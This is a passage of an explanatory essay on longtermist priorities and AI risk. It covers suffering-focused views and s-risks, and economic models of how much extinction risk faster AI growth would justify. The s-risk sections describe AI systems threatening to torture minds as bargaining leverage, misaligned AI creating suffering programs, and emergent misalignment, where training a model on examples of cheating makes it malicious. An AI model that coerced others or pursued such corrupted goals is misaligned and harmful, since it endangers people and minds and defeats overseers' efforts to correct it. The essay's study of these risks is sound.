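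Whoever seizes resources in space first may keep them by default. The Sun produces about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill suggests that new space laws could make any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people would oppose such a rule now, since hardly anyone expects it to matter soon.

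Where nobody knows the right answer, he wants new laws and institutions to expire unless lawmakers renew them. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, whose temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years and took another four.

AI could also help people use the extra time well. Developers could speed up work on tools for fact-checking, forecasting and diplomacy, and an independent agency could rate models on whether they improve their users' judgement. MacAskill calls his goal "viatopia", a condition with very little existential risk and many futures still open, in which society can work out what to aim for.

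### Whether to slow the transition

For someone who accepts the model, better decisions can justify a delay just as a lower risk of extinction can. Raising the future's expected quality from 10% to 10.1% makes it 1% more valuable. With a 3% risk per century from other dangers, that gain justifies a delay of about 33 years, the same as reducing extinction risk by one percentage point.

The timing of the delay matters, because rules for space and digital minds may get little serious attention until powerful AI is close. MacAskill wants to slow the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, since this would postpone many important decisions at once. He admits that limits on software would be hard to enforce and that the United States and China might each fear the other was racing ahead. But he thinks the leaders of both countries would find an economy that doubled every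 six months threatening. Each country would probably find out if the other sped up, so they could start with small pledges, such as a yearly limit on new power stations, and continue as long as both complied.

Some ways of slowing down could make the future worse. A country with a long lead would have time to slow down, and so would a single international project, but either might end up with unchecked power. MacAskill therefore favours ways of slowing down that spread power among several companies or countries. A pause that depended on a powerful enforcement body could have the same drawback as the world government in Forethought's example. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the quality of the future, if we survive, is 10% of the best possible. If a pause cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, but the body enforcing it permanently lowered quality to 9.7%, expected value would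 fall slightly, from 8% to 7.95% of the best. A strict follower of maxipok would still support the pause.

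## Suffering-focused priorities: preventing the worst outcomes

MacAskill's model measures a future by how close it comes to the best one humanity could reach, while people with suffering-focused views look first at how much misery it contains. They think preventing extreme suffering is more urgent than creating happiness, so they fear a future that spreads misery through space more than they fear human extinction.

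### From strict to mild versions

The strictest version is negative utilitarianism, which holds that one outcome is better than another only if it contains less suffering, so no amount of joy could make up for one extra headache. Milder versions also count happiness but give suffering more weight. Someone who gives suffering 10 times as much weight as happiness would think an hour of agony worth causing only if it brought more than 10 hours of equally intense joy.

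People with other moral views can reach similar priorities. Prioritarians might, because beings in constant agony would be the worst off. People who hold the Asymmetry and people who think inflicting harm is much worse than failing to create something good might too.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research organisation that tries to prevent s-risks. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) compares some of the better possible futures to Omelas, the city in an Ursula Le Guin story where everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Some citizens walk away when they learn this, and people with suffering-focused views tend to sympathise with them.

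One reason to give suffering a high weight is that the worst human pains seem far more intense than the greatest pleasures. But this may be an accident of evolution, and technology might one day produce pleasures as intense as the worst pains. Someone who relied only on the difference in intensity would then have to give suffering less weight, while someone who thinks that nobody misses out when a happy person never exists could still give it a high weight.

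### Why extinction is not the main disaster

Extinction would end human suffering, while a civilisation that spread through space could contain far more of it than Earth ever has. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth carries on indefinitely much as it is now, and a 10% chance that Earth's present level of misery spreads to a million planets. Abolishing all suffering in the first scenario would reduce expected misery by 0.1 planets' worth, while lowering the chance of the second scenario to 9% would reduce it by 10,000 planets' worth.

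The Center on Long-Term Risk compares reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets win a utopia, others bring great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some bring misery on an unprecedented scale. On this view, reducing extinction risk is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds the weight one gives to suffering relative to happiness. Some prominent members of the effective altruism movement privately put that ratio at a million to one. The Center thinks this is far too high, partly because technology has so far made life worse for farm animals. At a ratio of a million, even someone who gives suffering a weight of 1,000 would see extinction as a terrible loss, whereas at a ratio of 10, anyone with a weight above 10 would expect survival to do more harm than good.

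An s-risk can also threaten a future that is wonderful for nearly everyone. In one of the Center's examples, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already has 10³⁵ happy ones. There would still be 10 billion happy beings for each unhappy one, so hardly anybody would prefer extinction, but anyone who cares about suffering would want to prevent the event.

The best-known book on the subject, Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, concentrates on s-risks that are realistic and avoidable. As Rozas (2023) explains in a review of the book, Baumann's case depends on these risks being more than negligible and on present actions being able to change them. The second condition is harder to meet, for the same reason that longtermists struggle to show which early choices will help.

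Some longtermists reply that survival keeps options open, because later generations could stay on Earth or settle space very carefully if they decided that suffering mattered most. But a civilisation thoughtful enough to do that would probably avoid the worst outcomes anyway. Most of the danger comes from futures where careful people lose control before they have decided what matters most, and keeping humanity alive does little to prevent those futures.

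### Why people with these views reject causing extinction

A standard objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would justify killing everyone painlessly. People who work on s-risks give several reasons for rejecting any such plan.

Most people want humanity to continue, and s-risk researchers need their cooperation. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects space settlement to increase suffering, yet recommends making it less dangerous without opposing other people's hopes for it. AI developers might adopt a safeguard against the worst failures if a friendly colleague suggested it, but they would not listen to a movement that wanted them dead.

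Moral uncertainty is another reason to avoid extinction. Someone who is 70% sure that only suffering matters still has to consider a 30% chance that extinction would irreversibly destroy something of immense value.

Violence would also probably backfire. A war or plague that killed billions would cause enormous suffering and probably leave survivors. They might rebuild civilisation with crueller values and more hostility between states, then develop powerful AI under worse conditions than today's. If someone used AI to kill everybody, the AI systems might then settle space and create minds that suffer.

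These reasons are enough for anyone with a mild view, who also counts the good lives that extinction would cut short. They are less reassuring about the strict view, because they are only practical and would not apply to someone who was certain of that view and had a painless method that could not fail. Many people see that as a reason to reject the strict view. Others keep a suffering-focused theory of which outcomes are better but add a duty to respect people's lives, which forbids killing even when it would lead to a better outcome.

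### How AI could lead to s-risks

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three kinds of suffering: suffering that is a by-product of some large-scale goal, suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, and suffering from processes nobody controls. Most worries about AI concern the first two.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an s-risk can be fairly likely even if each specific scenario is unlikely. Ten independent scenarios with a 2% chance each would give an 18% chance that at least one happens. The scenarios are not independent, though. If all ten required computer programs that can suffer, and there were a 5% chance that such programs are possible, the chance of at least one scenario happening could not exceed 5%.

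#### Threats between powerful agents

Suppose two AI systems of similar strength compete for resources, and only one of them cares about suffering. The other could threaten to create and torture vast numbers of minds unless its rival gave way. If the rival refused, the threatener might carry out the threat so that others would believe its future threats.

Rational agents should usually be able to avoid costly conflict. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) discusses political scientist Robert Powell's argument about two countries that dispute a territory they can't divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, one country would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each of them 20. Their expected payoffs from war are 40 and 20. If both trusted a simulation of the war, they could assign the territory by a lottery with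 the same odds and expect 60 and 40.

Such deals fail when the parties can't trust each other to keep them, or when each has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff. AI could help with both problems if systems could inspect one another's code. But better ways to make binding promises also make it easier to commit to threats.

Clifton uses the game of Chicken to show the danger. Two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves alone loses 1 point, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. If they choose independently, in equilibrium each goes straight 10% of the time, and they crash in 1% of games. If each lost 1,000 points in a crash, they would crash once in a million games. Higher stakes therefore make rational players more careful, as long as they can still swerve. But a driver who visibly throws out the steering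 wheel forces the other to swerve. Both therefore have a reason to do it first, and if they do it at the same time, they will crash. Clifton worries about similar "commitment races" between AI systems or the people who oversee them.

The weakest assumption is that powerful agents would carry out threats that had failed. Carrying out a failed threat uses up resources and gains only a reputation for following through, and very capable agents should be good at finding settlements. The danger is greatest if they make rigid commitments early, before they understand one another. It is also greater when the victims are third parties, because the threatener then has less to lose by carrying out the threat.

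#### Cruel or fanatical rulers

Althaus and Baumann worry in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* about leaders with strong "Dark Tetrad" traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had such traits, but they needed millions of people to obey them, and they eventually died. AI could remove both limits, leaving nobody able to restrain a sadistic ruler.

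Althaus and Baumann admit that the evidence linking leaders' personalities to the broader causes of bad futures is fairly weak. Historians may also notice cruel traits more readily in leaders who did great harm, which would exaggerate the connection.

A ruler could do similar damage out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanatical ideology as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It also reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the criteria for analysis. Some of these respondents agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever, chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the worst people, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The share who gave all three answers was between 11% and 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between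 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

Answers to such strange questions in an online survey are poor evidence about what anybody would do with real power, but they make it harder to assume that no future ruler would want eternal punishment. A fanatical state that controlled only 1% of the reachable universe could still cause suffering on an astronomical scale if its neighbours left it alone.

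The step from absolute power to cruelty on that scale is the least certain. Dictators have used terror largely to stay in power, and a ruler whose machines could never rebel would need it less. The s-risk requires a ruler who wants suffering for its own sake, or who doesn't care about the suffering their other aims cause.

Almost every moral view supports keeping such people out of power, but screening for them is difficult. A clever psychopath can lie on a questionnaire, so Althaus and Baumann want measures that are hard to fake, perhaps using brain scans. *What is malevolence* likewise warns that people with these traits can be hard to recognise. Suppose 1% of candidates for high office are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. About 85% of the people it flags would be harmless. A government could also use the test to discredit its opponents.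 In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be important but knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on its top priorities. Securing AI systems against theft and coups may help more, because it doesn't require anyone to judge a leader's character.

#### Digital minds as tools

An AI system with almost any ambitious goal would benefit from more resources. To use them, it might build factories, robots and supercomputers that simulate whole worlds for research. Some of the programs they run might be able to suffer. If the system's goals gave no weight to suffering, it would create such programs for even a slight gain in efficiency. Natural selection has similarly produced pain in vast numbers of animals without aiming at it.

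The worry that AI will create suffering programs assumes that programs can suffer, that their suffering is a by-product of useful work, and that no one in control objects. The second assumption seems the weakest. Pain helps animals learn, but a superintelligent engineer might find methods that involve no feelings. Useful programs might also be happy, as the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges. If AI created equal amounts of happiness and suffering, someone who weighed them equally would be indifferent, while someone who gave suffering three times as much weight would call it a disaster.

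#### Almost successful alignment

An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips would value minds only as tools. A system whose developers had tried to give it human values would care about minds and might fill the universe with them, so a small mistake in its goals could cause more suffering. If it were told to create as many happy minds as possible, it might use a faulty definition of happiness and create minds that suffer. Or it might protect only the minds its designers had recognised as conscious, while simpler ones suffered in games and simulations. If a system did care about people, a hostile rival could also try to coerce it by threatening them.

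Such a near miss would cause an s-risk only if the mistake survived testing, people couldn't correct it later, and the flawed goal produced suffering. The last condition is the most doubtful, because most mistakes would probably lead to no more suffering than an indifferent AI would cause. Nobody has a good estimate of how many would be worse.

Experiments on current models give a little evidence that training can produce malice as well as indifference. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the center's staff helped write the original paper and later showed that training on examples of a model cheating on its tasks can have the same effect. A hostile chatbot is still very different from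 an AI system that runs a civilisation and aims to make people suffer.

### One alignment technique at several weights

Knutsson (2025) notes in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* that reducing one of these dangers can increase another. Suppose a new alignment technique makes AI more likely to pursue something close to human values. The invented figures below show its effect on three possible outcomes.

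| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Chance without the technique | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 20% | 15% |
| Good future | 100 | 1 | 79% | 83% |
| Terrible near miss | 0 | 100 | 1% | 2% |

The technique adds 4 units of expected happiness and 1.04 units of expected suffering. If suffering counts w times as much as happiness, the technique's value is 4 − 1.04w, which is positive only when w is below about 3.8.

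Developers might be able to improve the technique. One version could cut extinction risk to 15% without making a near miss more likely, which would be worth 5 − 0.05w. Another could also halve the chance of a near miss, to 0.5%, which would be worth 5.5 + 0.445w.

| Weight on suffering | Original technique | Near-miss risk stays at 1% | Near-miss risk falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | +5.0 | +5.9 |
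| 3 | +0.9 | +4.9 | +6.8 |
| 10 | −6.4 | +4.5 | +10.0 |
| 100 | −100 | 0 | +50 |
| 1,000 | −1,036 | −45 | +451 |

A strict negative utilitarian would ignore the happiness and reject both the original technique and the version that leaves the risk of a near miss unchanged, because each adds some suffering. Everyone in the table would support the version that halves the risk.

Someone with a weight of 10 can oppose the original technique without being pessimistic about the future. Without it, the futures in which humanity survives contain about 44 units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Deflecting an asteroid would make all these futures more likely in the same proportion, so this person would support it. They oppose the technique because the futures it adds are much worse than average, with under 4 units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

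### Where the work differs from mainstream AI safety

Much AI safety research aims to make systems do what people want. People focused on suffering also want systems to fail harmlessly when that effort goes wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving the best one, which would require getting nearly everything right. For instance, developers could keep early systems open to correction and avoid giving them a complete set of human values to pursue. Many other safety researchers would support both measures. But once the worst failures look unlikely, most of them would move on to larger risks, while someone who gives suffering a high weight would still work to cut the probability of those failures from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand.

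S-risk researchers pay far more attention to bargaining between AI systems than the rest of the field does. One proposal Clifton discusses is to give an AI system a surrogate goal, so that it treats the destruction of a worthless object, such as a particular metal sphere, as being as bad as the torture of living beings. A threatener would then have as much to gain by threatening the sphere, and nobody would suffer if the bargaining failed. For this to work, the threatener would have to believe that the system really cared about the sphere, and the change must not make threats more common.

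Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves no side worse off. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk began drafting policies that would make AI systems more likely to use such methods, and planned to turn the policies into practical requests to AI companies in 2026. It was also studying when promoting these methods might backfire.

The Center's experimental work is closer to ordinary AI safety. It led work on inoculation prompting, in which trainers explicitly ask a model for the bad behaviour in its training examples so that it is less likely to behave that way when nobody asks. It has also investigated whether training AI on zero-sum games makes models spiteful. Its plans for 2026 included hiring one to three more researchers for this work and raising $400,000. *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) explains that many promising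 technical measures against s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider safety community, so a small organisation needs their trust.

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* suggests that the worst outcomes are most likely when several risk factors occur together. For example, a cruel ruler might do far more damage in a world without strong rivals or laws that protect digital minds. If so, reducing any one factor is useful even when nobody can predict which disaster it will prevent.

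### Whether alignment work and delay help

General alignment work is probably good on suffering-focused views, but less clearly so than on other longtermist views. An AI system that cared about suffering would use fewer minds that might suffer, or design them to be content, even if that made it slightly less efficient. The benefit could be enormous if indifferent AI would otherwise create large numbers of suffering workers. The risks of near misses and threats count against alignment work. Since nobody can yet measure the benefit or these risks, the safest contribution is to make the alignment work that will happen anyway less likely to fail in the worst ways.

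On this view, the harm from delaying AI is small compared with the benefit of making an s-risk even slightly less likely. Waiting a year for AI that could end poverty and disease would mean at most one more year of Earth's present suffering. If a terrible future would put that much suffering on each of a million planets every year for a billion years, lowering its probability by one in 10¹⁵ would prevent as much expected suffering as the year's delay would add. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste uses the same kind of reasoning, so people who distrust such enormous numbers there should distrust them here too.

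For those who accept the reasoning, the case for a delay depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers s-risk. Extra time could go into bargaining research, laws on digital minds and protection against coups. But a pause might let more states and companies catch up, which would create more opportunities for threats and commitment races. A permanent ban on superintelligence could appeal to a strict negative utilitarian, because it would probably confine most suffering to Earth. But it would also deprive other people of the future they hope for, so the case for cooperation counts against it.

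Different s-risks can also call for opposite kinds of pause. Clifton thinks a single dominant power is, at first sight, safer than several because it would have nobody to fight, though research on international relations suggests the comparison is less simple. Someone worried about threats between rival AI systems might therefore want a pause that preserves one cautious developer's lead, while someone who fears a cruel ruler would want several powers that can restrain one another, even at some risk of conflict.

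## How income, longevity and discounting set the risk worth taking

Two people who agree on whose lives count can still accept very different risks from AI if they disagree about the value of a higher income, a longer life or a benefit that comes later. Jones (2023) built the best-known economic model of these disagreements in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where he asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. People in this model can refuse to use AI, unlike in his later model of safety spending.

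### When to stop a risky AI

Suppose that running a powerful AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate g each year and adds a yearly chance δ that everyone dies. A planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. To keep the problem simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then enjoy the same higher consumption forever. Expected welfare is proportional to:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

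The first part is the chance of survival. In the second part, c₀ is consumption today and u is the value of a year of life at a given level of consumption, on a scale where death is zero.

One more year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) through growth and removes δ × u(c) through risk. The planner should therefore keep the AI running as long as:

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) < g/δ

The left side, v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If an American's remaining 40 years are worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

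At 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, another year of AI brings a gain worth 10% of consumption and a loss worth 6%, so the planner should go ahead. At a 2% yearly risk, the loss is 12%, so the planner should stop at once. The gain and loss are equal at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones made up both the 1% and 2% figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

As people get richer, v rises, and gamma determines how fast. With a gamma of 1, v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a gamma of 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is just 57% higher than today, after four and a half years and with a 4% risk of extinction.

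The table applies the same rule to smaller yearly risks, still with 10% growth. Each entry gives the number of years to run the AI and the total chance of extinction.

| Yearly risk | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | stop at once | stop at once | stop at once |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5.3% | 5.7 years, 2.8% |
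| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 2.6% | 14 years, 1.4% |

With a gamma of 1, a safer AI leads to a larger total risk, because people keep it running much longer. No economy could grow by 10% a year for 940 years, so the lower entries in that column mostly show that the assumption breaks down for very large gains. With a gamma of 2, the total risk worth taking never exceeds 5.4%, however fast the economy grows.

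The difference arises because any gamma above 1 limits how good money can make a year of life. With a gamma of 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 on Jones's scale, and a year of unlimited wealth is worth 7.

People on low incomes have more to gain and should accept more risk. With a gamma of 2, an American with half the average consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while one with twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. But the formula fails for the very poor, because it gives life no value at about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average US consumption, and billions of people live on less. The model therefore describes a choice for a rich country much better than a choice for the world.

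#### Growth without AI

The simple model also assumes that the economy stands still once the AI is off. Another economist's extension adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the growth and the risk over time. Only the extra 8 points of growth then count in favour of AI, and extinction destroys a future in which people would have become richer anyway. With a gamma of 1, the planner should continue as long as:

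v < (g − h)/δ − h/ρ

Here h is ordinary growth and ρ is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4% and a yearly risk of 1%, the limit is 7.5 instead of 10. The AI should run for 15 years instead of 40, and the total risk falls from 33% to 14%. At a discount rate of 2%, the AI should run for 10 years. At a discount rate of 1%, people should never start it, because patient people care more about the growth they would have without AI. With a gamma of 2, people should not start the AI at any of these discount rates.

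The extension also tests a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by 5% or 10%, in a case where AI would bring 30% growth. The pause improves welfare only if gamma is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the cut is 10%.

### Why longer lives matter more than income

An AI that could make the economy grow by 10% a year would probably also improve medicine, and Jones's second model allows for this. In this model, people either adopt AI permanently, with a single immediate chance of extinction, or never adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year and the death rate may halve, which would raise life expectancy to 200.

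Total welfare is the sum over everyone alive at each moment, with less weight on later years. Births add people to the sum and deaths remove them, so the net discount rate is ρ − b + m, where ρ is pure time preference, b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. In the main case this is 2%. With a gamma of 2, welfare per person alive today is:

7/(ρ − b + m) − 1/(ρ − b + m + g)

Without AI this comes to 325. Faster growth alone raises it to about 342, so the tolerable risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Faster growth and a halved death rate together raise it to 458, which makes the tolerable risk 29%. Halving the death rate alone would give a tolerable risk of 26%, so almost all of the increase comes from longer lives.

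Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, because better medicine adds years of life and extinction removes them. Extra income can only raise the value of a year from 6 towards 7, but each extra year adds at least 6, and the hundredth adds as much as the first. If a technology adds a 0.5% yearly risk of extinction and cuts the yearly risk of dying from other causes by the same amount, each person's chance of surviving the year doesn't change.

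| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Unlimited income | Unlimited income, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 2 or 3, unlimited income justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does, but if gamma is exactly 1, it would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds the latter result unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with values above 1.

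The assumption of a ceiling is weak because estimates of gamma come from how people value more of the things they can already buy. They don't capture the value of new goods, such as antibiotics, which even the richest person in 1800 could not buy. If AI brought new goods that raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, the tolerable risk at a gamma of 2 would be 53% even without longer lives. The tolerable risk is therefore small for someone who expects AI to bring mainly more of what money buys now, and far larger for someone who expects it to transform what a year of life can be like.

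The case for longevity has a similar weakness, because it counts the second century of a life as fully as the first. Bostrom's gamma of 0.26 applies to years of life and Jones's gamma of 2 to income, so the two estimates don't conflict. Doubling a lifespan is worth a risk of death of up to 50% if years keep their full value, but only up to 29% with a gamma of 0.5 for years. People who hold the total view can ignore this problem if they think a year is worth the same whoever lives it, but people who count only the living have to decide how much they value a second century of life.

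### How discounting changes the answer

In these models, giving more weight to the future can be a reason to accept either less or more risk of extinction.

#### Income gains fade and longevity gains last

Jones tests the effect of patience by lowering ρ − b, the net discount rate before deaths are counted, from 1% to −0.45%. A negative rate means births add weight to later years faster than time preference removes it. At a gamma of 2 and with unlimited income, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect mortality, but rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality.

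If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the advantage of adopting it is temporary. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner, while extinction would remove every later year. The more weight the distant future gets, the less risk is worth taking, and at a net discount rate of zero no risk is.

A lower death rate is a lasting advantage. In the patient case, the net discount rate, which includes the death rate, is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. At those rates, a steady benefit that lasts forever is worth about 180 undiscounted years of that benefit without AI and 2,000 with it. The total is about eleven times as large with AI, so roughly a one-in-eleven chance of getting it is enough to make the risk worth taking.

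#### The launch date can move either way

In Bostrom's timing model, discounting usually postpones the launch if life afterwards is longer but no better. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay from about 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best choice at the same discount rate is to launch immediately.

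The table gives the best delay in years for an initial risk of 50%, with the same safety progress.

| Discount rate | Later life equally good | Later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 |

If life is equally good before and after the launch, people lose nothing by waiting a few years, provided they survive. But they might die before the launch and miss the long life that would have followed, though discounting makes the later centuries of that life worth less. If life would be much better after the launch, waiting also delays the improvement, which matters more to impatient people.

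From Bostrom's formulas one can work out how much better life must be for discounting to bring the launch forward. The ratio of later to present quality has to exceed:

1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

Here m₀ and m₁ are again the death rates before and after launch, and r is the rate of safety progress. Impatience becomes a reason for speed if daily life improves enough, and the faster safety progresses, the smaller the improvement needed. If safety work removes 50% of the risk a year, an improvement of 4% is enough. If it removes 10%, the improvement has to be 23%, and if it removes 1%, life has to be more than three times as good.

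Discounting has a simpler effect on the choice between launching at once and never launching. If later life is longer but no better, a 3% discount rate lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to 44%. As in Jones's model with lower mortality, patient people accept more risk because they value the extra years more.

#### Extinction at a later date

AI could also make people rich for a while and then kill everyone. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider an AI takeover that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year but leads to certain extinction at a known date. Without discounting, nobody should accept this, because an endless future has infinite value and one that ends does not. With any positive discount rate, a late enough extinction is acceptable. At a rate of 3% and a gamma of 1.5, extinction has to be at least 196 years away.

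The verdicts for zero and positive discount rates are closer than they sound. As the rate falls, the earliest acceptable date moves further off, to 613 years at 1% and more than 3,500 years at 0.2%, and the verdict at zero is the limit of this trend. That verdict also assumes that humanity would otherwise survive forever. A constant background risk of extinction works like a positive discount rate, so the verdict for a positive rate applies to anyone who expects such a risk.

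Discounting has a different effect if AI might kill everyone at once. The table gives the tolerable one-time risk for the same 30% growth. The last column repeats the calculation using a gamma of 1.5 and Jones's value of 6 for a year of life.

| Discount rate | Gamma of 1 | Gamma of 1.5 | Gamma of 1.5, with a year of life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 4.3% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 12% |
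| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 16% |

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures support this for a gamma of 1, where the gap between fast and slow growth keeps widening and continues to matter. For a gamma of 1.5, the opposite is mostly true because slow growth eventually reaches the ceiling too.

The tiny risks in the third column result mainly from an implausibly high value of life and have little to do with discounting. Growiec and Prettner put the zero point of welfare at a consumption of 1 unit, and their results correspond to a present consumption of about 47,000 units. With a gamma of 1.5, life today is already 99.5% as good as any amount of money could make it, so growth can add almost nothing. The same assumptions make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption instead of 6.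 If it is worth 6, the tolerable risk at a 3% discount rate is 16% instead of 0.28%, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction is 63 years away instead of 196. Patience still lowers the tolerable immediate risk, but the conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe depends on the higher value of life.

Their estimates of what people should pay for safety need similar care. At a gamma of 1, a discount rate of 3% and 30% growth, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Their consumption would still grow by 30% a year. Since that growth makes up an eightfold loss in seven years, they would live as they would otherwise have lived seven years earlier.

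It is also unclear whether gamma is the right measure of caution about extinction. Growiec and Prettner admit that their model uses one number both for how evenly people want to spread their spending over time and for how much existential risk humanity should accept. Nobody knows how closely the two are related.

#### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, distinguish extinction risk from ordinary mortality as reasons to discount the future. A selfish person discounts equally for both, since either would end their life. Someone who cares about a family line can partly make up for individual deaths by having children, but no number of children protects the family against extinction. They conclude that people have less incentive to invest in avoiding extinction as the threat of it grows.

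That is true of some investments. If the risk of extinction is 1% every year, humanity can expect another 100 years, and lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 11 years. If the risk is 10% every year, humanity can expect only 10 years, and the same cut adds about five weeks. But removing a tenth of the risk lengthens the expected future by 11% in both cases. The paradox is weaker still for a single dangerous launch, because survivors no longer have to discount later years for that danger.

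### What is left of the 91%

Jones's finding that a patient society should accept a 91% risk of extinction, which looks like a longtermist argument for haste, depends on the assumption that the birth rate stays the same when people live twice as long. Halving deaths then makes the population larger as well as lengthening lives. In the patient case, population growth is half a percentage point higher every year, forever. After a thousand years, the population would be about 150 times what it would have been without AI, and the additional people account for most of the value used to justify the 91% risk.

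Jones gives another example to show that a high acceptable risk does not require endless population growth. In this example, the number of births each year is fixed and life expectancy doubles, which eventually doubles the population. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting should then accept a risk of up to 50%. That is well below 91% but still very high, and it still depends on having twice as many people alive at a time.

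Setting the birth rate in the formula to zero counts only people alive now. At a gamma of 2, with 10% growth and half as many deaths, the tolerable risk is then 29% with a time preference of 1% and 52% with no time preference. Patience still raises the tolerable risk, but not much above 52%, because halving the death rate only doubles a person's expected life. For the tolerable risk to exceed 90%, someone who counts only the living has to expect much better medicine, like the 35-fold gain in life expectancy in Bostrom's model.

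The average view gives two answers, depending on what one averages. If one averages welfare at each moment, population growth and individual mortality both drop out of the discount rate, as Growiec and Prettner show. A world where people live to 200 has no higher average on any given day than one where they live to 100, if their days are equally good. Longer lives then justify no extra risk, and only the income gain does. At a gamma of 2 and 10% growth, that gain justifies a risk of 3.5% at a time preference of 1%, and about 0.5% at a time preference of 0.1%.

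Averaging over whole lives gives nearly the opposite result. Suppose people in the past had 30 good years each, and later generations, who would vastly outnumber everyone before them, would have 80 without AI and 160 with it. Extinction now would leave the average near 30 years rather than zero. The tolerable risk is then about 62%, higher than for someone who adds up welfare in the 50% example.

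Even on the total view, the 91% depends on a fixed birth rate. If limited land, food or energy kept the population at the same size, each extra year for an old person would mean one year less for someone new, and total welfare would hardly change. Only the income gain would then justify any risk, and the more patient the decision-maker, the closer the tolerable risk would be to zero. Birth rates have fallen in most countries where people now live longer, so assuming a fixed rate is far from safe.

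AI might also increase the number of births, or of digital minds that count as people. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) rewrites the model in terms of population growth and supposes that AI raises it from 1% to 2% a year. If each additional person counts in full, the tolerable risk is 52%. If each additional person counts for less as the population grows, it is 36% under one formula and 8% under another. The 36% figure depends on the unit used to count people. Its formula sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the present population has no value except as a base for growth. The 8% figure is more credible because it starts from today's actual population.

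The 91% figure therefore applies to a longtermist who holds the total view and expects longer lives to mean a much larger population. Even that person has little reason to take such a gamble, because the model considers only immediate adoption or none and leaves out the option of adopting later. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and on the total view a delay of a few decades loses very little value.

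### Setting limits without pricing lives

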